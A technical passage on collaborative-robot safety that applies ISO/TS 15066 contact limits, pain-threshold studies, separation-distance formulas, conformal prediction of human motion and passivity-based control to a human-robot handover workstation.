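To see what the readings lead to, Kirschner and colleagues drove four commercial arms into a device that measures collision forces, set up to represent a hand or a back that cannot move. The force on the hand was supposed to stay at 280 newtons. The formula for a free hand allows the Franka arm to move at 1.29 metres per second. The researchers did not run the test at that speed because they expected the force to exceed 500 newtons, the most the device can take.

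Kirschner and colleagues then treated the hand as immovable and used the standard's half-mass rule, which reduced the Franka arm's speed to 0.40 metres per second. They measured 289 newtons near the middle of its workspace and 228 further out, reasonably close to the 280-newton limit. The same method failed for a Techman arm, which produced 427 newtons at 0.28 metres per second. For the back, the formula mostly overestimated the force. The Franka arm reached at most 191 newtons where the limit was 420, so it could have moved faster. They conclude that engineers should not use the formula to predict clamped impacts on the hand, and should rely on forces measured on the robot.

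The figure of 0.34 metres per second for the trapped forearm is therefore a starting point for tests on the real arm, which may show that it is too high or too low.

### How heavy the robot arm is

The half-mass rule gives a robot arm one effective mass in every posture and direction. In reality, a light tap from the side may swing only the outer links, while a push from another direction has to move most of the arm. The effective mass along a direction $u$ depends on the joint positions $q$:

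$$
m_u(q) = \left( u^{\top} \Lambda_v^{-1}(q)\, u \right)^{-1}, \qquad \Lambda^{-1}(q) = J(q)\, M(q)^{-1} J(q)^{\top} .
$$

Here $M(q)$ is the arm's inertia matrix, which relates joint torques to accelerations. The Jacobian $J(q)$ converts joint speeds into the velocity of the contact point, and $\Lambda_v^{-1}$ is the part of $\Lambda^{-1}$ for straight-line motion. The formula requires an accurate model of the arm's mass, including any workpiece in the gripper, and a prediction of the collision's direction.

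Kirschner and colleagues computed an effective mass of 2.9 kilograms for the Franka arm in their test with this formula, and 5.54 kilograms with the half-mass rule. Using the lower value raises the speed limit for the trapped forearm from 0.34 to 0.47 metres per second. In most postures the half-mass rule overestimates the effective mass and slows the robot more than necessary, but in others the true effective mass is above 5.5 kilograms and the rule allows too high a speed. An arm stretched almost straight and striking along its own length is an extreme case, because its joints can hardly give way in that direction. The specification advises against any contact in such postures.

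In the tests on the immovable hand, the more accurate mass predicted force less well than the half-mass rule did. Kirschner and colleagues let the Franka arm move at 0.55 metres per second, the speed that the computed mass allowed, and measured 413 and 347 newtons instead of 280. Part of the reason may be that the arm's motors keep driving until the controller has detected the contact and braked. The researchers say that a usable model would have to include, among other things, the arm's sensitivity to contact and its braking distance. The half-mass rule may have come closer because its excess mass happened to make up for the motor forces it leaves out. If so, replacing the rule with the exact formula removes an unplanned safety margin.

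Adding a gripper and part that together weigh 1 kilogram lowers the speed limit for the trapped forearm from 0.34 to 0.31 metres per second. The limit for the free forearm hardly changes, because the reduced mass depends mainly on the lighter of the two bodies. An arm with seven joints can hold the gripper in one place with its elbow in different positions. Zanella and colleagues describe controllers that use this freedom to choose postures with a low effective mass in the likely direction of impact.

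### Tissue, contact area and edges

The model treats the forearm as a linear spring, so 160 newtons compress it by 4 millimetres and 320 newtons by 8. Real tissue is soft at first and stiffens as it compresses, and it resists fast compression more than slow. A material that stiffens late absorbs less energy than a linear spring before reaching the same force and depth, so the linear model can permit too much speed. Behrens and colleagues call the linear model a considerable simplification, but they cite other work in which it estimated peak impact force well.

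The formula omits contact area, which Zanella and colleagues bring in through the pressure limits. They interpret the tabulated forces as applying to a contact area of at most 1 square centimetre, and infer that the arm may move twice as fast if the area is 2 square centimetres. This seems optimistic. If the force limits are literature estimates for blunt surfaces, as Behrens and colleagues report, they may already be based on a broad contact, and the calculation would then count the larger area twice.

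Recent measurements do not fit a simple proportion either. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed square aluminium blocks of three sizes against six sites on the arms and hands of 11 men. At all six sites, the middle block, with sides of 14 millimetres, needed the most force to cause pain. If pain depended only on pressure, the largest block would have needed the most. Just above the elbow, pain began at an average of 20 newtons with the small block, 64 with the middle one and 32 with the large one, which has almost three times the area of the middle one.

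When the researchers numbed the skin with a cream, the large block needed 77 newtons to reach the pain threshold at the same site. They suspect that the load shifts from the skin to deeper tissue, but do not settle on a mechanism. The study tested 11 men with a hand-cranked device and is too small to replace any limit, but it does give a reason not to raise the speed just because a contact surface is large.

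For small contacts, the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit. On the forearm it is 180 to 190 newtons per square centimetre, depending on the exact spot. A blunt corner that touches half a square centimetre may therefore press with only about 90 newtons, which lowers the robot's maximum allowed speed for the trapped forearm from 0.34 to 0.19 metres per second.

The standard's method does not cover sharp edges, and the standard tells users to avoid them, but the bracket in the running example has one. Thumm and colleagues limit the energy of an edge against a clamped hand to 0.02 joules, which allows a 5.545-kilogram arm to move at up to about 0.085 metres per second. They also cite experiments in which a body part that could recoil suffered critical skin injuries only at 5 to 20 times the impact speed of the clamped case. The two speed limits for the blunt forearm contact above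 differ by a factor of about four, so knowing whether a hand is trapped matters even more when the part is sharp.

### Newer pain measurements and the people behind them

Since 2016, several groups have repeated the pain measurements, and their results support some of the standard's force limits better than others. The table compares the limits for slow, blunt pressing with the 75th-percentile values measured in two of these studies. Behrens and colleagues used a foam disc 30 millimetres across, and Han and colleagues used a soft rubber probe.

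| Body site | Limit in ISO/TS 15066 | Onset of pain, Behrens and colleagues | Onset of pain, Han and colleagues | Most bearable, Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forearm muscle | 160 N | 100 N | 45 N | 236 N |
| Chewing muscle (face) | 65 N | 40 N | 36 N | 110 N |
| Back of the hand | 140 N | 150 N | 96 N | 460 N |
| Forehead | 130 N | 110 N | 111 N | 413 N |

The standard's limits are close to what Behrens and colleagues measured for the hand and forehead, but not for the forearm. The distribution they fitted to their data implies that 160 newtons on the forearm muscle would hurt about 95% of a workforce that is 70% male. Their proposed limits of 100 newtons for pressing and 170 for impact would lower the forearm speed limits to 0.21 metres per second if the arm is trapped and 0.70 if it is free. A 40-newton limit for the face would mean a speed limit of 0.06 metres per second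 when the head cannot move.

Impact tests show the same tendency. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* used a 13-kilogram pendulum to strike 37 young men on the upper arm and thigh, which were free to move. The 75th percentile of the pain threshold for the upper arm was 168 newtons with a wedge and 272 with a rounded surface, compared with 300 in the standard. For the thigh it was 255 and 311, compared with 440. Behrens and colleagues strapped the body part in place, used a smaller contact surface, and found 115 and 204 newtons. Two careful studies of the same muscle can thus differ by a factor of two, and because permitted speed is proportional to force, the robot's speed limit can differ by the same factor.

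A limit can be above the onset of pain and still be below the threshold for injury. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier work in which the first injuries needed about three times the force that caused slight pain. Han and colleagues pressed on all 40 of their volunteers until the pain became unbearable, and found redness or minor bruising in only a few. They suggest basing limits on the most that people can bear, so that robots can work faster. That would change the aim of ISO/TS 15066, which is to keep contact below the onset of pain. For the forearm, however, the current limit already seems to allow pain in most people, while probably preventing injury from blunt contact.

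Most of these volunteers were healthy men, and all of those tested by Han and colleagues were in their twenties. Behrens and colleagues included women and found a clear difference between the sexes at many sites. For pressing on the bone just above the wrist, the fitted 75th percentile was about 75 newtons for women and 110 for men. Lucas and colleagues cite studies in which older people and people with obesity felt pain at lower loads. A workstation staffed mainly by older women would need lower limits than those in the table.

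Engineers nevertheless apply the limits to groups of people who were never tested. *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* describes a study in which participants worked next to a KUKA arm set to stop at a torque of 25 newton-metres. The researchers divided this by the arm's reach of 0.8 metres to get a collision force of 31 newtons, and judged the arrangement safe because the standard allows 65 newtons even on the face. But the participants may be more sensitive than the healthy adults on whom that limit is based, or slower to pull away. The 31 newtons is also the force of a steady push, whereas the first peak of an impact depends on speed and mass.

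Behrens and colleagues stress that the limits apply only to the exact spots tested, because sensitivity varies even within a small area of skin. Like Han and colleagues, they tested the face by pressing on the chewing muscle at the jaw, so a limit of 65 newtons there does not apply to the eye. The doctors advising Behrens and colleagues ruled out tests on the neck muscle because of nearby nerves, so the group estimated its proposed limits for that muscle by scaling up values from the temple.

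### The cost of not knowing what the robot might hit

Zanella and colleagues calculated how much slower a robot must move when it lacks information about the person. They placed a simulated Panda arm at points 5 centimetres apart throughout its workspace, with its gripper flange pointing down, and computed the effective mass in 20 directions at each point. If the effective mass is known, and it is also known that the robot can only hit a forearm that is free to recoil, the robot may move at 1.69 metres per second on average. The half-mass rule reduces this to 1.32 metres per second. If clamping is always possible, the limit is 0.34 metres per second.

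The robot loses the most speed when it doesn't know which body part is in the way. It must then assume that any contact will be with the face, which limits it to 0.15 metres per second if the head can recoil and 0.10 if the head might be trapped. Zanella and colleagues report a more than tenfold difference between full knowledge and worst-case assumptions. At the workstation, carrying a part over the last 60 centimetres would take about half a second at 1.32 metres per second and six seconds at 0.10.

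The safe speed of 1.69 metres per second is an average over postures and directions. In some of them the safe speed is lower, so a controller would have to compute the limit for the arm's current posture. The simulated arm also had no gripper and carried nothing.

The faster limits are safe only if the robot's information about the worker is correct. If the robot mistakes a trapped forearm for a free one and hits it at 1.32 metres per second, the model predicts a peak force of about 620 newtons, nearly four times the limit for pressing. If the worker leans in and the robot hits their face at that speed, the predicted peak is about 570 newtons, almost nine times what the standard allows. A designer who wants the robot to move faster than 0.10 metres per second therefore needs a reliable way to tell the face from the forearm and to detect possible clamping during the motion, as well as a bound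 on how far the worker can move before the robot has slowed down.

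## Setting a separation distance and modelling how people move

If the arm crosses the table faster than the contact limits allow, it must stop before the worker can touch it. Speed and separation monitoring expresses this requirement as a minimum distance between the arm and the worker. An engineer can measure how quickly the arm brakes but usually has to assume how quickly the worker will move, and that assumption accounts for most of the distance.

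### The protective separation distance

Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, give the distance from ISO/TS 15066 as a sum of six terms:

$$
S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r .
$$

The table applies it to an arm that moves at 1.0 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes for 0.3 seconds.

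| Term | Meaning | Value at the workstation |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | The person's travel while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.64 m |
| $S_r$ | The robot's travel before it starts to brake | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | The robot's braking distance | 0.15 m |
| $C$ | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
| $Z_d + Z_r$ | Errors in the measured positions of person and robot | 0.07 m |
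| $S_p$ | Protective separation distance | 1.06 m |

The robot meets the constraint when the distance to the nearest part of the person is at least $S_p$. For light curtains and similar sensors, the intrusion allowance comes from ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective devices. It sets $C = 8(d - 14)$ millimetres, where $d$ is roughly the size in millimetres of the smallest object that the sensor reliably detects. The allowance of 0.10 metres used here corresponds to a $d$ of 26.5 millimetres.

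The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 puts the formula in a normative annex, so anyone who claims compliance has to follow it. The contents list of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) labels the annex on contact limits as informative only. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the revision also ties separation monitoring more explicitly to functional safety, meaning the reliability of the sensors and software that enforce the distance.

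The 1.6 metres per second is a walking speed. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a safety equipment maker, the 2024 edition uses 2.0 metres per second for arms and hands. If that gives a distance above 0.5 metres, the designer may recalculate with 1.6 metres per second, but may not use a distance below 0.5 metres. According to ISO's description of the standard's scope, these speeds are based on practical experience and exclude running, jumping and falling, so they don't account for a worker who trips and falls towards the arm.

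### Why the distance rules out a handover

A worker who takes a part from the gripper has a hand within a few centimetres of it, so a required distance of 1.06 metres rules out the handover. Better brakes or a slower arm would shorten the distance. The table uses the same reaction time, intrusion allowance and errors. The slower arms are assumed to brake at the original rate of 3.3 metres per second squared.

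| Arm | Required distance |
|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s, as above | 1.06 m |
| 1.0 m/s, braking in half the time | 0.75 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.66 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.50 m |
| Barely moving | 0.37 m |

Halving the braking time cuts the person's travel by 0.24 metres but the robot's by less than 0.08. The required separation still prevents a handover while the arm is moving, however slowly. Even if the arm is barely moving, a hand at 2.0 metres per second can cover 0.20 metres during the reaction time, and the allowances for intrusion and errors add 0.17. The worker could take the part from a motionless arm, but the arm could not adjust to the position of the hand or yield to a pull. In the handover tasks of *Human-Robot Gym*, the arm therefore slows to 5 millimetres per second before any contact.

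For the rest of the motion, a controller can solve the formula for the robot's speed. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the solution as

$$
v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a T_r)^2 + 2a(d - C_0)} - a T_r - v_h ,
$$

where $d$ is now the current distance, $v_h$ the person's speed, $a$ the robot's deceleration, $T_r$ its reaction time, and $C_0$ the intrusion allowance and errors together. With the workstation's values, the arm may move at 1.0 metre per second when the worker is 1.06 metres away and at 0.42 when the worker is 0.60 metres away. The robot cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) use a simpler rule. A laser scanner watches a warning field and, inside it, a protective field, and the permitted speed falls in a straight line from full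 speed at the outer edge of the warning field to zero at the edge of the protective field.

Designers sometimes assume that people move more slowly. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses a human speed of 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small. This gives a separation distance of about 0.35 metres for an arm moving at 0.3 metres per second. If the person moved at 1.6 metres per second, the distance would have to be 0.18 metres longer. The lower speed may be realistic for a seated worker, but a designer who uses it should have measurements of how fast that worker's hands move.

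### Worst-case reachable sets

The separation distance assumes that the person heads straight for the robot and that the robot heads straight for the person. A reachable set describes the situation in more detail. It contains every position that a body part could occupy by a given time if it never exceeds a stated speed. In its simplest form, for a body part $j$ measured at position $\hat p_j$, it is a growing sphere:

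$$
\mathcal{H}_j(t) = \left\{\, p : \lVert p - \hat p_j \rVert \le r_j + \delta + v_{\max}(t + \Delta) \,\right\} .
$$

Here $r_j$ is the radius of the body part, δ the largest measurement error and Δ the longest measurement delay. The robot may carry out a motion if none of its links enters any of these spheres before the robot has stopped. If the bounds on speed, error and delay are correct, the person cannot touch a moving robot. This guarantee does not depend on probabilities or on what the person intends to do.

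Modelling people's movement in more detail saves a lot of time. Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tabletop tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and replayed the recordings to a simulated arm that was moving objects nearby. When the arm stopped whenever anyone came within 1.17 metres of its base, it covered 6.8% of the path it would have covered without restrictions. With reachable sets based on a human speed of 1.6 metres per second, it covered 59.2%. A real arm using the reachable sets covered 55.9%.

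The guarantee fails if a person moves faster than the assumed speed. Suppose a worker lunges to catch a falling part, and their hand moves towards the robot arm at 3 metres per second from 1.06 metres away. Even with perfect sensing, the hand meets the arm after 0.28 seconds, while the arm is still moving at 0.4 metres per second. A designer can raise the assumed speed, but in this example each extra metre per second adds 0.40 metres to the required separation distance.

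### Predicted distributions and chance constraints

People rarely move at top speed in the worst possible direction. A model trained on recordings of human movement can predict which positions are likely, and the designer can then limit the probability of contact. Such a limit is a chance constraint. For a hand at the uncertain position $h(t)$ and a gripper at $g(t)$, it reads

$$
P\big(\lVert h(t) - g(t) \rVert \ge r\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon ,
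$$

where $r$ is the smallest acceptable distance and ε the accepted risk. If the prediction is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres in every direction, a sphere of radius 13.8 centimetres around the predicted position contains the hand with a probability of 99.99%. Keeping the gripper at least $r$ outside this sphere satisfies the constraint for ε = 0.0001.

The robot can now work much closer to the person, but the 99.99% is only as reliable as the predicted distribution. The constraint depends on the rarest movements, which the model has few examples to learn from. If the training data contain a thousand calm reaches for a part but no sudden movements, such as swatting at a wasp, they don't show how wide the distribution's tails should be. Limiting the risk at each moment also permits a larger risk over a whole motion, because each additional moment is another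 chance for the prediction to be wrong.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction corrects the size of the predicted region by checking earlier predictions against what people actually did. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, apply it to the joints of the human body. Their model takes two seconds of camera images and predicts the positions of 13 joints over the next 0.4 seconds, together with its own estimate $\sigma$ of the uncertainty for each joint and moment. They run the trained model on separate calibration recordings and divide each prediction error by σ. They then sort the $n$ resulting scores and take the one at rank

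$$
\big\lceil (1-\epsilon)(n+1) \big\rceil .
$$

If this score is α, the region for a new prediction is a sphere of radius ασ. The sphere contains the true position with probability at least 1 − ε, however poor the model is, because a poor model produces large scores and therefore large spheres. Coverage of 99.99% requires at least 9,999 calibration samples.

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that swapping it with any of them would not change their joint distribution. Repeated samples of the same person doing the same work may come close to meeting this requirement, but a new worker, a different task or a sudden lunge may violate it.

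Thumm, Frei and colleagues compared several human models on Human3.6M, a public collection of motion recordings, aiming for 99.99% coverage. They reported the spheres' volumes, and the radii below correspond to the median volumes.

| Human model | Joint positions outside the sphere | Median radius | Predictions with at least one joint outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case at 2.0 m/s | 5 per million | 55 cm | 0.29% |
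| Normal distribution, not calibrated | 6,800 per million | 14 cm | 18% |
| Conformal, for each joint and moment | 160 per million | 28 cm | 1.3% |
| Conformal, for the whole prediction | 1 per million | 46 cm | 0.05% |

The uncalibrated distribution missed 68 times as often as intended, so a chance constraint built on it would have allowed far more risk than its stated limit. Calibration doubled the radius and reduced misses to 160 per million, still above the target of 100. The whole-prediction version also exceeded its target, with a miss rate of 0.05% instead of 0.01%. The calibration recordings came from one person and the test recordings from another, which may explain both gaps.

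A coverage of 99.99% for one joint at one moment also means lower coverage for the whole motion. Each prediction contains 130 such positions, and at least one of them was wrong in 1.3% of predictions. A designer needs to know whether a coverage rate applies to a joint, a moment or the whole motion.

The conformal spheres for each joint have half the radius of the worst-case ones and less than a seventh of the volume. Some of this advantage comes from the speed of 2.0 metres per second assumed for the worst case, since assuming 1.6 would shrink the worst-case volume by up to half. The researchers also removed all test movements faster than 2.0 metres per second, so the comparison does not cover a violent lunge. The conformal spheres can fail well below that speed. A resting hand that suddenly reaches out at 1 metre per second travels 40 centimetres in 0.4 seconds, which is more than the median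 radius of 28 centimetres, although the spheres at the end of the prediction are probably larger than the median.

Most wrong predictions are harmless because the robot is somewhere else. To estimate how many would matter, Thumm, Frei and colleagues placed the failed predictions at random positions around a simulated robot, 265 billion times. With the conformal sets for each joint, the arm passed its safety check but still made contact in four cases. They calculated, with 99.999% confidence, that there would be at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. This is just under the limit of 10⁻⁶ for performance level d, the reliability class that collaborative applications commonly need. They stress that certification also requires other measures, such as protection against hardware and software faults.

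In the simulation, however, the person was in the robot's workspace for only 2.3 minutes per hour, while the worker at the handover table is there all the time. If the failure rate rises in proportion to that time, it would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 25 times the ceiling. The whole-prediction version would stay below the ceiling at about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, but its median radius of 46 centimetres is not much smaller than the worst-case radius. In a trial with a real Franka arm, the robot always stopped before the person could reach it, but the paper does not give the number of attempts.

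### When people adapt to the robot

Workers who notice that the arm always stops may begin to reach in earlier, or stop looking at it. The calibration data then no longer match how they behave. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) raises this objection to fixed-size conformal sets for mobile robots that drive through crowds. People respond to the robot, so a new robot plan changes the distribution of their movements and the guarantee no longer holds.

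One remedy is to keep updating the calibration during operation, but this needs a long warm-up with real people before the stated coverage applies. The crowd-navigation method instead simulates how people would respond to each new plan and recalculates the sets. Its guarantee depends on how closely the simulated people resemble real ones.

The Human3.6M recordings show people without a robot, so the coverage figures above don't test the effect of people adapting to one. Thumm and colleagues also recorded their tabletop tasks while the arm stood still, but when they repeated the comparison with people working beside the moving arm, the efficiency figures hardly changed. This supports their estimates of the time lost. It doesn't test a predicted region, because their reachable sets don't rely on predicting how people will behave. A worst-case set remains valid however much workers' habits change,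 as long as they stay under the speed limit.

Protective zones, like predictions, can become outdated when people adapt to the robot. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* proposes new zones and speeds for a cell after recording where its operators usually stand. If the robot then moves faster through an area that people seldom used, or leaves another area free, the operators may change where they stand, so it would make sense to repeat the recording after each change to the zones or speeds.

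### Delay, measurement error and hidden hands

The robot evaluates its constraint using a measured distance, so a perception error can make the constraint appear satisfied when the worker is actually too close.

Delay has the largest effect in the example. Every 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 0.26 metres to the separation distance, 0.16 from the person's movement and 0.10 from the robot's. Bricher and Müller measured the delay by flashing a light bulb and timing how long a camera system took to slow a KUKA arm. The delay was longest when the bulb lit up just after the camera had captured an image, because the system then had to repeat most of its processing. They reported that a person would move less than 1.4 metres during this delay with the four recognition methods they tested. That upper limit is greater than the entire separation distance at the workstation. The newer system by Thumm,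 Frei and colleagues takes a median of 66 milliseconds per prediction, during which a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second travels 11 centimetres. A safety calculation has to use the longest delay instead of the median, and the researchers leave guarantees on timing to future work.

Camera-based distances can also be wrong by more than the 7 centimetres allowed in the example. Bricher and Müller compared camera estimates with markers attached to one person. For the two methods that locate individual body parts, the depth error reached 15 centimetres when the person was less than 4 metres from the camera and could exceed half a metre beyond 5 metres. Allowing for errors of 15 centimetres for the person and 1 for the robot would make the separation distance 1.15 metres. Even that may be too little, because Bricher and Müller's error limits are the average error plus one standard deviation,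 and if errors follow a normal distribution, about one in six is larger than that.

A missed detection is harder to include, because no fixed error term covers a hand that the camera does not see. In tests by Bricher and Müller, pose estimation had trouble with partly hidden limbs, and in certain poses the system did not recognise a person at all. At the workstation, the part can hide the hand that reaches for it. If the software then treats the workspace as empty, the arm speeds up while the person is reaching in. A reachable set can cover the gap by growing from the last measured position, but after half a second it has grown by 0.8 metres and the arm will probably have to stop.

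Thumm, Frei and colleagues bridge such gaps with earlier predictions, which cover at most 0.4 seconds. They acknowledge that the calibrated coverage does not apply to these reused predictions. A separate monitor is meant to detect unfamiliar images and movements, on which the model may fail. In the main test, it classed the inputs as normal for all but 2 of the 436 failed predictions.

### Whether a prediction can support a safety claim

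Parma and colleagues argue that constant worst-case assumptions make collaboration impractical. In simulated runs of 15,000 seconds (just over four hours), a UR10e arm repeated a pick-and-place task near people whose movements came from recordings. A conventional controller that always assumed the person was approaching at 1.6 metres per second completed 41 cycles. Their controller, which uses the person's measured speed and acceleration, completed 789. Bricher and Müller found a smaller benefit in tests with one person on a real screwdriving task, where cycle times were 15% shorter than with a laser scanner.

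The human model accounts for only part of the difference between 41 and 789 laps, because the new controller could also leave its planned path to avoid the person, and it reached 93% of its waypoints instead of all of them. The comparison measured laps, waypoints and speed, but not how often the arm came too close to the person. In a test with a real arm, the arm was sometimes still moving towards the person when the predicted distance was below the minimum, because the person had approached faster than the controller estimated. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger safety margin for such cases, which would reduce the time saved.

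Thumm and colleagues take the stricter position in their work on reachable sets. They call a method provably safe only if it covers every movement up to the assumed speed, and they reject an earlier method because it treats the person as stationary. To address the complaint about slowness, they keep the worst-case set but allow contact at safe energies. In the replayed tabletop tasks, this raised the arm's efficiency from 59.2% to 92.6% without predicting what people would do. The lost time therefore seems to come more from having to stop before every possible contact than from the cautious model of the person.

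Supporters of prediction can reply that worst-case sets depend on statistics too. A camera only estimates the hand's starting position, so the worst-case model in the comparison above still missed 5 positions per million after all movements above its speed limit were removed. The conformal sets for whole predictions missed fewer and had a smaller median size, though they were larger in the most uncertain cases. Safety standards already rate protective functions by their failures per hour, so a measured failure rate is a familiar kind of evidence. But the rate applies only to people and situations like those in the test, and it stops applying without warning when a worker does something new.

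For the workstation, it seems best to use the worst-case set to determine whether the arm may move, and to use predictions for planning, such as choosing a path away from the hand or slowing down early. A wrong prediction then delays the task but does not remove the protection. The exchange is impossible under either model, because any region that contains the worker's hand also contains the place where the gripper has to be. Protection over the last 0.37 metres therefore has to come from the contact limits.

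## Stating a stability condition for a robot in contact with a person

The contact limits protect the worker from a blow while the gripper covers the last 0.37 metres. They do little to constrain what happens in the next second, when the worker has grasped the part and the gripper still holds it. The hand and the arm now push each other, and each responds to the other. A stability condition has to rule out corrections that grow with every exchange, without relying on a model of the worker.

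### Lyapunov stability for one moving mass

Consider the arm in one direction only, as a mass $m$. Its controller pulls it towards a target like a spring of stiffness $k$ and slows it like a damper of strength $d$. If $x$ is the distance from the target and $v$ the velocity, the motion follows

$$
m\dot v = -kx - dv .
$$

The target is stable in the sense defined by the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov if, for every bound ε, however small, there is a bound δ such that any motion starting within δ of rest at the target stays within ε of it. If the motion also returns to the target, the target is asymptotically stable. Checking this definition directly would mean solving the equation for every possible start. Lyapunov's method instead looks for a function $V$ that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and never increases during the motion. Here the energy will do:

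$$
V = \tfrac12 m v^2 + \tfrac12 k x^2, \qquad \dot V = v(-kx - dv) + kxv = -dv^2 \le 0 .
$$

With the Panda arm's 5.545 kilograms, a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre and a release from rest 5 centimetres from the target, $V$ starts at 0.375 joules and cannot rise, so the arm never moves more than 5 centimetres from the target or faster than 0.37 metres per second.

When the worker's hand adds a force $F$, the rate becomes $\dot V = -dv^2 + Fv$, and its sign depends on $F$. Proving that $V$ falls would require an equation for $F$, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Passivity of Velocity-Sourced Impedance Control* (2019) points out that no comprehensive model of human dynamics exists. The same worker may hold one part loosely and the next one tightly. The target is also unclear, since the worker may want the part somewhere other than the robot's target position.

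Contact causes a further problem because, as Zhang, Dai and colleagues explain, the equations of motion switch abruptly between free motion, impact, sticking and sliding, and a single Lyapunov function often stops being valid at the switch. In a handover, for example, the system changes from an arm holding a part, to an arm and a hand joined by the part, to an arm alone.

### Passivity and why coupled systems stay stable

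Control engineers usually avoid modelling the person by requiring the robot to be passive. With $S$ as the energy stored in the robot and its controller, the condition is

$$
S(t_1) - S(t_0) \le \int_{t_0}^{t_1} F v \, dt .
$$

The right-hand side is the work that the hand does on the arm. The arm may store this energy or turn it into heat, but it can never give back more than it has stored and received. Integrating the rate of $V$ shows that the mass with its spring and damper meets the condition. The inequality depends on the person only through the force and velocity at the contact point, which sensors can measure or estimate.

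Now suppose that the hand is passive too, with its own stored energy $S_H$. Hand and arm move at the same velocity where they meet, and their forces on each other are equal and opposite, so whatever work one receives, the other has done. Adding the two inequalities cancels the work:

$$
S(t_1) + S_H(t_1) \le S(t_0) + S_H(t_0) .
$$

The total energy cannot rise, so it serves as a Lyapunov function for the pair even though the formula for $S_H$ is unknown. A passive robot therefore stays stable in contact with any passive environment, which is why Zanella and colleagues call passivity stronger than ordinary stability. *A hybrid model-based evolutionary optimization with passive boundaries for physical human-robot interaction* (2022) notes that two systems that are stable on their own may become unstable when coupled.

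A calculation for the workstation shows how this can happen. Suppose the arm uses admittance control: a sensor measures the worker's force, and the arm moves as a light virtual object would under that force. The virtual object has a mass $M$ of 5 kilograms and a damping $D$ of 20 newton-seconds per metre, and the motors follow its motion with a lag τ of 0.05 seconds. If the worker lets go, the arm comes to rest. If the worker holds on with an arm that acts like a spring of stiffness $k_h$, the motion dies away only when

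$$
k_h < \frac{D}{\tau} + \frac{D^2}{M} = 400 + 80 = 480 \text{ N/m} .
$$

A worker with a relaxed arm can guide the part easily. If the worker tenses and the stiffness of their arm passes 480 newtons per metre, the part begins to swing back and forth about 1.4 times per second, and each swing is larger than the last. The lag causes this by making the robot arm give out energy whenever a hand moves it back and forth faster than about 1.4 times per second. A monitor that checks only speed would not react until the swings reached 3.8 centimetres to either side, when the gripper would reach 0.34 metres per second, the limit for a trapped forearm.

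*Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization* (Dinc, Daş and colleagues, 2026) cites an admittance controller designed to suppress the oscillations that arise when people stiffen their arms.

### The objection that people are not passive

Muscles turn chemical energy into motion, so a worker can shake a part for minutes without receiving any energy from the robot. Reflexes also add energy, because they respond late. Suppose a reflex opposes displacement with a force of 100 newtons per metre, delayed by 0.05 seconds. For slow movements, the delay acts as a negative damping of 100 × 0.05 = 5 newton-seconds per metre, which adds energy to the motion instead of removing it.

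The standard framework, as *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* describes it, assumes that the person behaves like a passive element and does not intentionally generate energy to destabilise the robot. This fairly describes a cooperative worker's intentions, but a startled worker may destabilise the arm unintentionally.

A better reply treats passivity as a matter of degree. According to *Upper-limb Geometric MyoPassivity Map for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), the stability of the pair depends on how much energy the person's limb can absorb and how much the robot generates. The paper recommends estimating the limb's capacity in real time, so that the controller intervenes no more than necessary. A robot can also absorb more energy than it needs to. A damping of 20 newton-seconds per metre in the robot more than offsets the reflex's negative 5, but the worker then has to pull against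 a drag of 10 newtons to move the gripper at 0.5 metres per second. Engineers call a robot transparent if the person hardly feels it, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* treats the loss of transparency as a well-established drawback of passivity.

The inequality for the robot also holds whatever the person does. A worker who shakes the part can make the arm shake, but a passive arm returns at most its initial energy plus the energy the worker put in. This limits the energy the robot contributes, but it doesn't prove that the joint motion stays bounded when the person keeps adding energy.

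### Impedance control and a policy that changes stiffness

Impedance control makes the gripper behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to a target. In one direction, the law is

$$
m\ddot x + d\dot x + kx = F ,
$$

which is the mass from the beginning of this section with the hand's force added. With constant positive values of $m$, $d$ and $k$, the arm is passive.

A learned policy often chooses the stiffness as well as the target. It may keep the arm soft near the worker's hand and make it stiff to press a part into a fixture. If the stiffness varies with time, the stored energy changes at the rate

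$$
\dot S = Fv - dv^2 + \tfrac12 \dot k x^2 .
$$

The last term is positive when the stiffness rises while the virtual spring is stretched. Suppose the gripper is 5 centimetres from its target and the policy raises the stiffness from 300 to 1,000 newtons per metre. The stored energy increases by ½ × 700 × 0.05² = 0.875 joules, nearly three times the 0.32 joules that the tissue of a clamped forearm may absorb. The pull towards the target rises from 15 to 50 newtons. Without obstruction or damping, the arm would reach 0.67 metres per second instead of 0.37. A worker would receive this energy only if part of their body were in the way, and damping would remove some of it first.

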